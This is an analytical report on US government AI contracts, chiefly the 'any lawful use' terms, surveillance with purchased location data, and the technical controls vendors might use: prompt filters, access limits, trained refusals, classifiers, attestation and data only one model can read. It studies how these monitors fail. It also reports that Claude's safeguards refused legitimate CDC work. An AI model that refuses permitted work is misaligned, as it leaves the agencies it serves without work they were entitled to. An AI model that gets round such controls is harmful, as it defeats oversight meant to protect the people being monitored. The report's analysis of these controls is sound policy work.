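GSA's draft clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies" and overridden any conflicting vendor terms. Vendors would not have had to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training might have remained, but separate filters that enforced a usage policy probably could not have stayed in place.

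The draft would also have made misuse harder for a vendor to detect. It treated prompts, answers and logs as the government's property and required "eyes off" handling, so vendor staff could look at them only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. This is a sensible way to protect sensitive data, but it would have stopped a vendor that hosted its own model from reading the logs to check whether an agency was profiling residents. A vendor with enough bargaining power could have avoided this, because the draft let the parties to an individual order change both the licence and the data rules.

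Smaller companies would have had less choice. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-employee company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to guarantee that its AI supplier followed the clause, even though its only contract with that supplier was a standard online agreement it could not negotiate.

GSA published a revised draft in June after companies objected. It dropped both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals, as the law firm Jenner & Block noted. The new licence was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in each contract or order, according to the law firm Venable (2026). It also covered only commercially available features, which might help a vendor argue that the government had bought the model with its usual safeguards.

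GSA replaced an all-lawful-uses clause with something close to a purpose-bound licence. How much the new clause restricts an agency depends on how the order describes the work. An order for "translating and summarising tips" would exclude ranking residents by suspicion, while an order for "data analysis in support of the agency's mission" would include it.

A further version took effect on 19 October as a temporary policy until GSA makes a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists many changes since June but none to the scope of the licence, so the narrower wording is probably unchanged. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts. The government can now suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed performance problems.

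The October clause also defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used AI and that reveals how the government works or what it is doing out of public view. The March draft let vendors treat technical data as their own only if it contained no such information. If the October clause works the same way, the records that would show an agency drifting into domestic monitoring belong to the agency.

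Some companies had wanted GSA to drop the clause altogether. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir called it irrational to hold a company that runs a platform responsible for another company's model. Having separate companies supply the platform and the model also makes use restrictions hard to enforce, because the company that made the model and wrote the restriction may have no contract with the agency.

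### Location data without a warrant

Purchased location data shows how much an all-lawful-uses clause can permit. Many apps record a phone's location, and data brokers sell these records. A record typically contains a phone identifier, a time and coordinates, but no name. A buyer who tracks one phone for a week can often identify its owner, because few people share both a home address and a workplace.

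In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location history from a phone company. Lawyers at the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Department of War, concluded that the ruling did not apply to data the agency bought. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the agency then searched purchased records of Americans' movements without a warrant. Asked whether OpenAI's contract allowed the analysis of commercial data at scale, the company's national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this, which The Intercept showed was wrong.

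Suppose a military analyst with such data asks a language model which phones were near a base during a protest, where each one spent the night, and who lives at those addresses according to property records. The model then writes a page about each person, using their social media posts. Analysts working by hand could do this for only a few people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life" (quoted in Axios, *AI's mass surveillance problem*). *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Patel, 2026) gives a similar warning about the Pentagon's access to commercial language models.

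The table applies the terms described above to this analyst's request.

| Terms | Would they allow it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| All-lawful-uses clause | Yes | The government's view that it needs no warrant for data it buys |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Probably | Whether following the department's procedures makes monitoring "constrained" |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Probably not | Whether the analyst meant to track Americans or to find a foreign agent among them |
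| Google | Probably | Whether its language on mass surveillance is binding |
| xAI | Yes, as reported | Whether the contract contains limits nobody has disclosed |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes | The same view of the law |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | Sometimes | How broadly the agency described the work |

The department's directives might still stop the analyst, for example by requiring a foreign intelligence purpose. OpenAI's March additions are the only published terms that mention purchased data.

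### Would a court enforce the terms?

Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers most model weights and outputs, and they see other obstacles to enforcing AI companies' standard terms. A company could sue for breach of contract instead, but US copyright law sometimes overrides state contract law when a contract forbids copying that copyright law allows. Contracts also bind only the people who agree to them, which excludes someone who simply finds a model's output online.

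The lack of copyright matters less in a negotiated government contract. The department pays for a service and agrees to terms, so the vendor has a contractual claim regardless of who owns the weights. Strong copyright would add little, because an owner can generally sue the US government only for money, not for an order to stop. The lack of copyright could matter more when the client controls the deployment. If the agency kept using its copy after the vendor terminated the contract, the vendor might be unable to show that it owned anything the agency was taking.

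The conflict with state contract law mostly disappears too, because federal law governs the federal government's contracts. But state law would normally govern a contract between a model's developer and a company like Palantir, so the conflict could return there. That is a weakness in deployments where the developer's restrictions appear only in such a contract.

The problem of third parties applies in full. If the invented agency emailed its profile of the Detroit resident to the FBI, the agency's contract with OpenAI would not bind the FBI. The contract could forbid the agency to share such profiles, but if the agency did so anyway, OpenAI could act only against the agency, and the FBI could keep the profile.

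Government contracts also create problems that Henderson and Lemley did not have to consider. The government can usually end an ordinary procurement contract whenever it likes and order changes to the work. A vendor that won in court would probably receive compensation for its own losses, which are hard to identify when an agency profiles someone unconnected to the vendor. So a court may well find a negotiated restriction valid but be unable to make the agency stop violating it.

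### Who should set the limits

Department officials say they do not want to carry out mass domestic surveillance. They object to giving private companies the final say over how the department uses AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Democratic accountability is a good argument for this position, since voters can remove a president but not a company's board. A company with the final say could use it for worse ends, such as forbidding a regulator to use its model to investigate a business partner. Companies also change their policies. OpenAI once banned the use of its technology for warfare, then deleted the ban without announcing it.

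Some critics of the department also want limits to come from law. Tillipman argues that contracts lack the public debate and durability of a statute, and that these questions belong to Congress and the courts. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones than leave this to "private fiat".

The main argument for contract limits is that Congress has not put such limits into law. Amodei argues that where AI-driven mass surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with the technology. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the department already has enough policy on AI and autonomous weapons to avoid a regulatory vacuum. That may be true of weapons, but the department's policies have allowed its staff to search purchased location data without a warrant.

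Until Congress acts, a contract that leaves the limits to the law leaves them largely to the executive's own lawyers, who decide what is lawful unless a court disagrees. Courts seldom hear cases about secret profiling. This considerably weakens the democratic argument for deferring to the law, since no elected legislature has decided that the military may use AI to profile protesters from their phones.

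A vendor that refuses to supply one use also does not stop the government from pursuing it. Congress can still authorise the surveillance, and the department can build its own tool or buy another company's. The objection would be stronger if every capable vendor imposed the same restriction, because together they would have an unelected veto. That is unlikely, since seven companies have accepted "any lawful use".

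The government also makes policy through contracts. GSA's March draft would have required vendors to follow "Unbiased AI Principles" and keep what it called ideological dogmas out of their models' answers. Congress had not voted on that clause. The administration can argue that it was elected and the vendors were not, but that argument supports public rules, and most of these contracts are secret.

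As a compromise, vendors could publish their restrictions in full and let them lapse once Congress passes a law on the same subject. The public could then judge the wording, and elected officials would make the final decision. Rozenshtein said OpenAI could clarify its agreement only by releasing the contract.

Neither American contracts nor an American statute would likely protect the person in Aleppo on the call. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, criticises both the companies and US law for treating foreigners as legitimate targets of mass surveillance. Irion wants a binding international agreement, but acknowledges that most such agreements exempt national security.

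## What technical controls can and cannot bind

Under a contract clause, the client decides whether a request breaks the rule, and the vendor can object only afterwards, if it finds out. A technical control acts earlier, when someone sends the request or when the model answers. But it can use only the facts available to it, such as which account sent the request, which files the model opened and what the model wrote. Whether a request breaks a ban on domestic monitoring depends on who the work is about and what it is for, and those facts are often missing from the request.

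### One request, two uses

Two analysts at the hypothetical intelligence agency send the same request, "summarise these messages and list the contacts". One attaches forty messages from the phone of a militia commander in Aleppo. The other attaches forty messages that border officers copied from the phone of a student who lives in Detroit. The licence permits the first use and forbids the second. The answers look alike, since each is a short summary and a list of names.

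A filter that reads only the instruction has to treat both analysts the same way. Let p be the share of requests with this wording that break the rule. The filter's error rate is p if it allows them all and 1 − p if it blocks them all, so the lowest error rate it can reach is the smaller of the two. If one such request in a thousand is forbidden, the most accurate filter allows them all, including the forbidden ones. A more sophisticated filter would do no better, because the information it needs isn't in the instruction.

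Reading the messages as well would help here, since the student's messages probably mention Detroit. But if the commander had a cousin in Detroit, both analysts might submit the commander's messages, one to map the militia and the other to find out about the cousin. Reading the messages would not help then, because the whole input would be identical and only the analysts' reasons would differ.

Facts around the request could still distinguish the two. Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its social setting. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) lists the facts the theory uses: the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it passes between them. The table applies this idea to the agency.

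| Surrounding fact | Suggests a permitted use | Suggests a forbidden use | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the messages | Foreign intercepts | Phones copied at the border | Client |
| Where the people live | Abroad | Inside the country | Client, not always reliably |
| The analyst's assignment | An open case on the militia | No case, or a domestic inquiry | Client |
| Other requests in the session | More questions about the commander | Questions about the cousin's job and politics | Whoever keeps the logs |
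| Who receives the answer | Foreign intelligence staff | The domestic security service | Client |

A vendor that hosts the model can see the other requests in a session. It learns any further context only if the client attaches it to the request as a label, so a control that relies on that context is only as accurate as the client's labels.

A model can also produce a forbidden answer that the user didn't ask for. An analyst who asks only about the commander may also get information about the cousin. During its contract talks with the Department of War, Anthropic warned that using Claude for domestic surveillance could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", according to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

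### Limits on users, data and tools

Database designers have long tried to limit data use by purpose, an approach called purpose-based access control. They label data with its permitted and prohibited purposes. The system compares the labels with the purpose of each query and, in one method, rewrites the query to return only the data allowed for that purpose. If a hospital labels home addresses for "treatment" and "billing", a clerk who queries the database for a marketing campaign gets no addresses.

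The weakness is that the clerk states the purpose, and the database cannot verify it. The method works best when a person's job determines which purposes they can cite, so that marketing staff can never cite medical treatment as their reason.

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a search engine or an email account, make this harder. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* proposes taking the purpose from the user's request. The system turns each request into a short-lived certificate that opens only the tools the request justifies, even if the user's account normally allows more. An agent asked to translate a message could not also look up the sender's address. The paper acknowledges that the certificate doesn't prove that every later use of the answer respects the purpose. The agency's analyst could still paste the translated names into another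 system.

A simpler approach is to tell the model what it may do. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested this on three models with 200 tasks designed to elicit calls to tools outside the model's assigned role. Instructions such as "only call payments tools" failed in 4 to 37 percent of cases, depending on the model. Such instructions would probably fail less often in ordinary work, because the tasks were adversarial. The paper also tested a program that sits between the model and its tools, removes forbidden tools from the model's list and checks each call. Unauthorised calls fell to zero, and the program added less than two milliseconds per request. The zero follows from the design, because the program blocks any call to a tool outside the model's role, but it doesn't prevent misuse of permitted tools.

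The same approach can limit access to data. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system that gives an agent permission for particular resources, whether the agent reaches them through a programming interface or a web browser. The invented agency could let the translation model open the foreign intercepts and nothing else. The engineer who wanted to add the border phones would have to change a permission first.

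The agency could also remove details before the model receives them. Biega and Finck describe research in which developers blurred or deleted some of a classifier's input. They also describe simulations in which search and recommendation tools still worked fairly well after researchers shuffled data between users' profiles. A translation model rarely needs anyone's real name. If software replaced residents' names with codes, a request to "list the contacts" would return codes, and an analyst who wanted a name would have to ask a colleague with the key. However, the agency would need to know who is a resident, and the text might still identify someone by job, town and family.

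These limits deal well with two of the four ways that use can move beyond a licence, new users and new data. They also create a record, as buying new surveillance equipment used to. The record shows when a permission changed and who approved it, so the new use is no longer imperceptible in Koops's sense, though an outsider would still have to read the record to notice it.

Technical controls do little to stop the same users from taking on a new task with the same data. They also can't stop an agency from redefining the categories they enforce. The agency's lawyers can relabel a call with one domestic end as foreign, and the software will then apply the new label.

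Any such system also has to cover every way of reaching the data, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that agents make this difficult because a single action can affect several tools, other agents and outside services. The FBI had the same problem with much simpler software when its filtering tool bypassed the approval form.

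### Refusals trained into the model

A vendor can also train the model to refuse. Trained refusals need no connection to the vendor, so they are among the few controls that still work after a client has installed the model on its own systems.

Anthropic trains Claude on written principles that it calls a constitution. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that these include "respecting values such as individual privacy and political freedom". Anthropic has also disabled specific tasks, such as making biological or chemical weapons. The court found that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion".

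This is compatible with the Northern District of California's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means. A model can learn to refuse requests for a nerve agent recipe because the recipe is dangerous whoever asks for it, but whether a list of contacts is harmful depends on facts the model usually lacks. Training can probably make a model refuse a user who openly asks for a file on every organiser of a protest, but it can't enable the model to distinguish between the two analysts at the invented agency.

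Trained refusals are also hard to adjust. The department's version of Claude does not change once installed. If Anthropic found that this version was too willing to profile people, it would have to train a replacement, which the department would test before deciding whether to install. The department therefore has a say in how strict the next version is.

### Classifiers and rare misuse

A classifier is a separate program that scores prompts, answers or both for signs of a forbidden use. It can block what it flags or pass it to a human reviewer. The vendor can update the classifier without retraining the main model, as long as the vendor still has access to the system.

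Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose users at the agency send 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are forbidden. A classifier catches 90 percent of the forbidden ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 900 forbidden requests and 9,990 permitted ones:

900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

So about eight flags in a hundred are correct, and the classifier misses 100 forbidden requests. Someone would have to read all 10,890 flagged requests to find the 900 that are forbidden. Justice Department lawyers reviewed about 175 of the FBI's searches for Americans a week. At that rate, reading the flagged requests would take more than a year.

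The result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, which varies widely in published evaluations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested classifiers meant to block help with chemical and similar weapons. They wrongly flagged 1.50 percent of the questions in a standard chemistry test but 26.05 percent of those in a much harder one written by experts. Larger classifiers raised fewer false alarms, so the researchers expect the problem to shrink. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested newer classifiers with thresholds set to refuse only 0.1 percent of a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

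The table applies similar rates to the agency's million requests. It assumes that the classifier always catches 90 percent of forbidden requests, although a higher flagging threshold would usually catch fewer.

| False-alarm rate | Forbidden requests flagged | Permitted requests flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 26% | 900 | 259,740 | 0.3% |

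An intelligence agency's work would probably be closer to the expert chemistry questions than to ordinary chat. Its analysts routinely ask who knows whom, so much of their permitted work resembles the forbidden kind. These evaluations also concern weapons, where the danger is usually visible in the text. Their error rates are therefore a poor guide to those of a classifier for domestic monitoring, which would also face the identical-request problem.

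The computation needed to screen requests is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number a model computes while processing text by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that probes resisted misuse about as well as some much larger classifiers. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of one). The model itself needs roughly 54 billion, by the usual rule of two operations per parameter. A vendor or agency could therefore score every request with little extra computation.

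Developers reduce false alarms by pairing probes, which take little compute, with a second model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system in which a probe scores everything and a language model that needs more compute classifies the uncertain cases. If the agency sent all 10,890 flags to a second model that kept 90 percent of the correct flags and dismissed 90 percent of the false ones, 810 correct and 999 false flags would remain. About 45 percent would then be correct, but the system would have missed 190 forbidden requests instead of 100.

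The Gemini researchers' final test also included random long documents that they had not used in training. This is a sensible precaution for any classifier an intelligence agency might use, because a batch of intercepts is much longer than a typical chatbot question.

Reviewing users instead of single requests would help more. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, an analyst who sends 100 permitted requests can expect one flag, while one who sends 80 permitted and 20 forbidden requests can expect about 19. A reviewer who started with the most frequently flagged accounts would find the second analyst quickly. This assumes that false alarms are random, but they may cluster on an honest analyst whose job looks suspicious, such as one who traces the relatives of foreign hostages. The reviewer could resolve that by checking the case file, which a vendor normally can't do.

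### When a control stops legitimate work

The best-documented false alarms in a US agency occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Public health staff need to ask about dangerous pathogens, so their questions may well have resembled those the safeguards are meant to stop, though the court did not describe the prompts.

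Anthropic said it acted promptly once it learned of the problem. In an email to the Department of War, part of an exchange that began on 4 December 2025, it described the issue as "now almost resolved". The Northern District of California found no evidence that the CDC considered the limits malicious or careless, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

The refusals did more damage to Anthropic's relations with the Department of War, which had not sent the prompts. The department's lawyers repeatedly cited the incident as one reason it had lost trust in the company. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, was worried about relying on Claude during military operations. Fortune (2026) reported that he asked an interviewer what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight and left Americans at risk. This was a hypothetical, but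 the fear is reasonable for an official whose department had, until recently, only one model authorised for classified work.

Blocking a legitimate request can hurt people, just as permitting a prohibited one can. If a filter on domestic monitoring blocked 1 percent of permitted requests, the invented agency would lose 9,990 legitimate requests for every 900 violations the filter prevented. Some of those requests might concern an imminent attack. No agency is likely to accept that, and a vendor that insisted on it would soon have to remove the filter or lose the client.

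Flagging requests for later review instead of blocking them avoids the lost work and better suits evidence as weak as an 8 percent chance of a violation. The vendor could still automatically block the few requests that no context would excuse. But review protects people only if someone outside the unit reads the flags and can act on them, as the FBI audits showed.

Exceptions can also make restrictions less burdensome, but they need limits. A vendor could lift its restrictions for a whole agency or for one kind of work. Allowing the CDC to ask about pathogens makes sense because studying them is the agency's job. An intelligence agency could make the same argument for questions about who knows whom, but an exception that broad would remove most of the protection.

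### Proving which software is running

When the client controls the deployment, a vendor can't tell whether its filters are still in place. Hardware attestation addresses this. As the software loads, the chip computes a fingerprint of it, a number that changes if anyone alters a single character. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Someone elsewhere can verify the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the approved version.

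This could prove that an agency is running the approved model with the approved filter and logging program, without revealing anything about the prompts. Governments usually object to vendor oversight on grounds of secrecy. Italy refused to let Paragon inspect its spyware logs, but a government might accept a check that discloses only whether the logging program is switched on.

However, attestation does not show what the software is used for, and both analysts at the invented agency would be using the approved software. A fingerprint also covers only the machine that produced it, and it does not show that the approved filter works well. Someone must also receive the reports, and an inspector general inside the government would be more practical than the vendor, which may have no link to a classified network.

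### Data only one model can read

The controls so far act on the model or the system around it, while the last one acts on the data. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes "non-transferable examples", which are files altered so that only one chosen model can use them. The paper presents the method as a technical way to enforce purpose limitation after data has left its owner.

The method works because some changes to a model's input don't affect its output. For example, if a model receives the numbers 3 and 5 but uses only the first, changing the 5 to 905 makes no difference. A second model that adds the two numbers would return 908 instead of 8.

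Real models are more complicated, but the first layer of a neural network also multiplies its input x by a grid of learned numbers, W, and responds strongly to some patterns in the input and barely to others. Wang and colleagues use a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to rank these patterns by the strength of the response. They keep the patterns whose strength is no more than a threshold τ, and build random noise δ entirely out of them. The altered file is x̃ = x + δ. The authorised model's first layer then computes

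Wx̃ = Wx + Wδ, where ‖Wδ‖ ≤ τ‖z‖

and z is the set of random numbers behind the noise. With a small τ, the noise almost disappears. Another model has learned a different W and ignores different patterns, so the same noise disrupts it.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the disruption grows with the mismatch between the patterns the two models ignore. The proof covers only the numbers inside the models, so experiments are needed to show whether an unauthorised model then gives wrong answers.

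They tested five image-recognition models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. When they altered the photographs for ResNet-50, its accuracy fell from 80.3 to 80.2 percent, while none of the other four models exceeded 0.1 percent. The worst result was for SwinV2, whose accuracy fell from 80.9 to 71.7 percent on photographs altered for it, while another model classified 12.9 percent of them correctly. Models with the same architecture as the authorised one but different weights scored at most 1.2 percent.

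The method also worked on models that answer questions about pictures. The authorised model, InternVL3, saw its score change from 72.7 to 72.6 percent, while the score of an unauthorised model, Qwen2.5-VL, fell from 78.8 to 18.3 percent. In the hardest test, Wang and colleagues retrained unauthorised models on altered pictures with the correct labels attached. These models scored between 10.3 and 11.2 percent on a task with ten categories, about the same as guessing. Altering a picture took about a tenth of a millisecond.

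These are strong results for a method that needs few resources, but most of them concern pictures, and an intelligence agency would mainly want to protect text and speech. The data owner also needs access to the authorised model's weights, so the vendor of a closed model would have to share part of the model or alter the files itself. Ordinary file handling can also reduce the authorised model's accuracy. In one test, saving the altered pictures as compressed JPEG files cut it from nearly 99 percent to 68.4 percent.

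The method restricts which model can use the data. If it works on speech, the hospital in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example could release patients' recordings in a form that only its own model could use. An insurance company that obtained the recordings could not run another model on them, but it could use them if it also bought the hospital's model.

The invented agency is both the data owner and the client, so nothing would force it to alter its own intercepts. The method would be more useful when the agency shares them. The agency could give the domestic security service files that only the licensed translation model can read, so the service could not feed them to a profiling tool. But the service could still ask the translation model to list the contacts.

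Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the technique could obstruct legitimate audits. People can't read the altered files either, so an inspector would need the authorised model or the originals to check what an agency had done. They also warn that if a file is sent to the wrong model, the model may give a wrong answer without an error message. They recommend combining the technique with access control and attestation.

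### Claude Gov and OpenAI's cloud

Technical controls depend heavily on who runs the system, as two deployments at the Department of War show. Anthropic supplied Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, while OpenAI says it runs its own model for the department in the cloud.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's role after delivery | None in running the model | Runs the safety software |
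| Prompts | Hidden from the vendor | Checked by the vendor's classifiers, by its account |
| Monitoring | Records risk scores that the vendor can't read | Classifiers that the vendor can update |
| Power to intervene | The monitor can't block anything | Claimed, without details |
| Vendor's staff | Respond to feedback and requests | Cleared engineers and safety researchers involved |
| Evidence | Sworn statements that the government did not rebut | The vendor's own announcement |

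The evidence about Claude Gov comes mainly from Anthropic, but it has held up even though the government had strong reason to contradict it. Kaplan and the company's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said in sworn declarations that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

On 17 March 2026 Michael declared that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. He left that claim out of his next declaration, a week later. The government's lawyers eventually told the Northern District of California that access to installed models was not the department's true concern, and they relied on Ramasamy's description of how the department tests new models. Since the government had the most to gain from disputing Ramasamy's account of that access but used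 him as a witness, the account is probably right.

The declarations establish what Anthropic can't do, but not whether anyone at the department reads the risk scores. If an inspector general reads them, Claude Gov already has part of an audit system, but unread scores protect no one. The scores are also produced by a classifier and are as subject to false alarms as any other classifier's output.

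OpenAI has made much larger claims with less evidence. It announced that its arrangement would let it "independently verify" that the department respected its limits, and that it was confident nobody could use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. The announcement came a day after the agreement, so it described only a plan. OpenAI did not explain there what the classifiers look for, how often they are wrong, whether they block requests or only flag them, or what the cleared staff can see.

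Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was angry and ran a competitor, so his comment isn't independent evidence either.

OpenAI says its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud, and such weapons would need a model on the device. That physical constraint is real, but it doesn't prevent domestic surveillance, which an analyst can do just as well in the cloud. For surveillance, OpenAI therefore relies on its classifiers, staff and contract, and on existing law. The contract bans only "intentional" surveillance, so the classifiers would have to apply a standard based on intent, which they cannot directly detect.

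OpenAI's design is still better for enforcing a use restriction, if it works as described. A vendor that can see requests can look for patterns across a session, correct a bad classifier and notice a sudden rise in questions about residents. Cleared staff who work with analysts might learn about a new data feed that no filter would detect. Anthropic could not do any of these things with Claude Gov.

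OpenAI could also support its claims without revealing secrets. It could assemble pairs of identically worded requests, one from a permitted case and one from a forbidden case, and publish how often its system told them apart and how often it blocked legitimate work. An inspector with a security clearance could then repeat the test on a sample of the department's real requests.

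## What happened when Anthropic kept its limits

By the end of 2025, Anthropic had two use restrictions left in its terms for the Department of War and no technical means of enforcing either. Its only real power was to refuse to sign a contract without them. It refused, and the fight that followed is the best test so far of whether a vendor can keep a restriction that a government client is determined to remove.

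### From security clearance to blacklist

The two restrictions banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without a human making the decision. The department had worked under them since 2024 without treating them as a danger. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the department's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months while the restrictions were in force, then cleared it for Top Secret work.

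In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's shared AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. From December, Amodei and Michael, the department's negotiator, exchanged emails and draft clauses about those two. The emails were polite, and Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

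The public argument was less polite. In January Hegseth made "any lawful use" the department's standard term, and Amodei published an essay calling for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies". Newspapers began reporting on the talks.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, and take Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security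 and indispensable to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company could not agree "in good conscience". At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as War six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would stop a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

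Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude the same day, and an instruction at the State Department was to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party". The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. The department told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

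### A veto, or a warning label

Hegseth's main argument was that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions. An officer with minutes to stop an attack doesn't have time to wait for a vendor's executives to confer.

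Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with another of the department's software suppliers, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The record does not show whether the executive doubted the use was legal, moral, or within Claude's abilities. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, put the department's case more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

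This argument is strong for weapons, where a delay can kill people, but much weaker for mass surveillance. An emergency might require the department to investigate a few people quickly, but it is hard to think of one that requires profiling a large part of the population within minutes. The department nonetheless treated the two restrictions as one problem.

One of Anthropic's own two arguments was about reliability. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal autonomous warfare, and that on surveillance work it might gather more about Americans than the user intended. He wrote that the company proposed the limits because it knew the models' "edge cases, and failure modes", not to second-guess how the military ran its operations.

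Anthropic also argued that the law is out of date, saying AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology's *Unopposed Motion* (2026), which asked the appeals court to accept a brief supporting Anthropic, made a similar argument about AI-assisted domestic surveillance.

The reliability argument suits the weapons restriction best. A vendor knows more than its client about how its model fails, and the restriction could end once the model is good enough. The argument doesn't work for surveillance, because a model that profiled millions of Americans accurately would be worse for them than one that made many mistakes. The surveillance ban has to rest on the gap in the law, where Anthropic's engineers have no special expertise. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".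 The statement was candid, but it made it easier for Hegseth to accuse the company of imposing an ideology.

### Why there were two cases

Hegseth had used two statutes. One, from 2010, lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by anyone. Challenges to an exclusion under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged everything else, including Trump's order, in the federal trial court in San Francisco.

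| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law | The designation under the 2018 law |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge suspended all three | 8 April: court refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the department, 2 to 1 |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, the dispute was over a contract term |
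| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Effect | The government may not enforce the three measures | The department and its contractors may not use Claude in the department's systems |

The first rulings differed, an early sign of how the judges would weigh the interests. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin restored the position before 27 February. In Washington, the appeals court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The court left the label in place but agreed to hear the case quickly.

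### The San Francisco ruling

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Much of her evidence came from officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

The government replied that it would have imposed the same penalties even if Anthropic had refused the clause without saying so publicly. Lin did not believe this. The restrictions had been in place for two years, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The penalties came a day after Amodei's public refusal. The government had also argued in court that its real fear was a secret change to a future model, regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin pointed out that, if so, signing would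 not have spared Anthropic the penalties.

She also found that the department had misused the 2010 law. She read it as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, not at a company openly refusing a contract term. The law also requires the secretary to consider milder measures first, and nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had. The department's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

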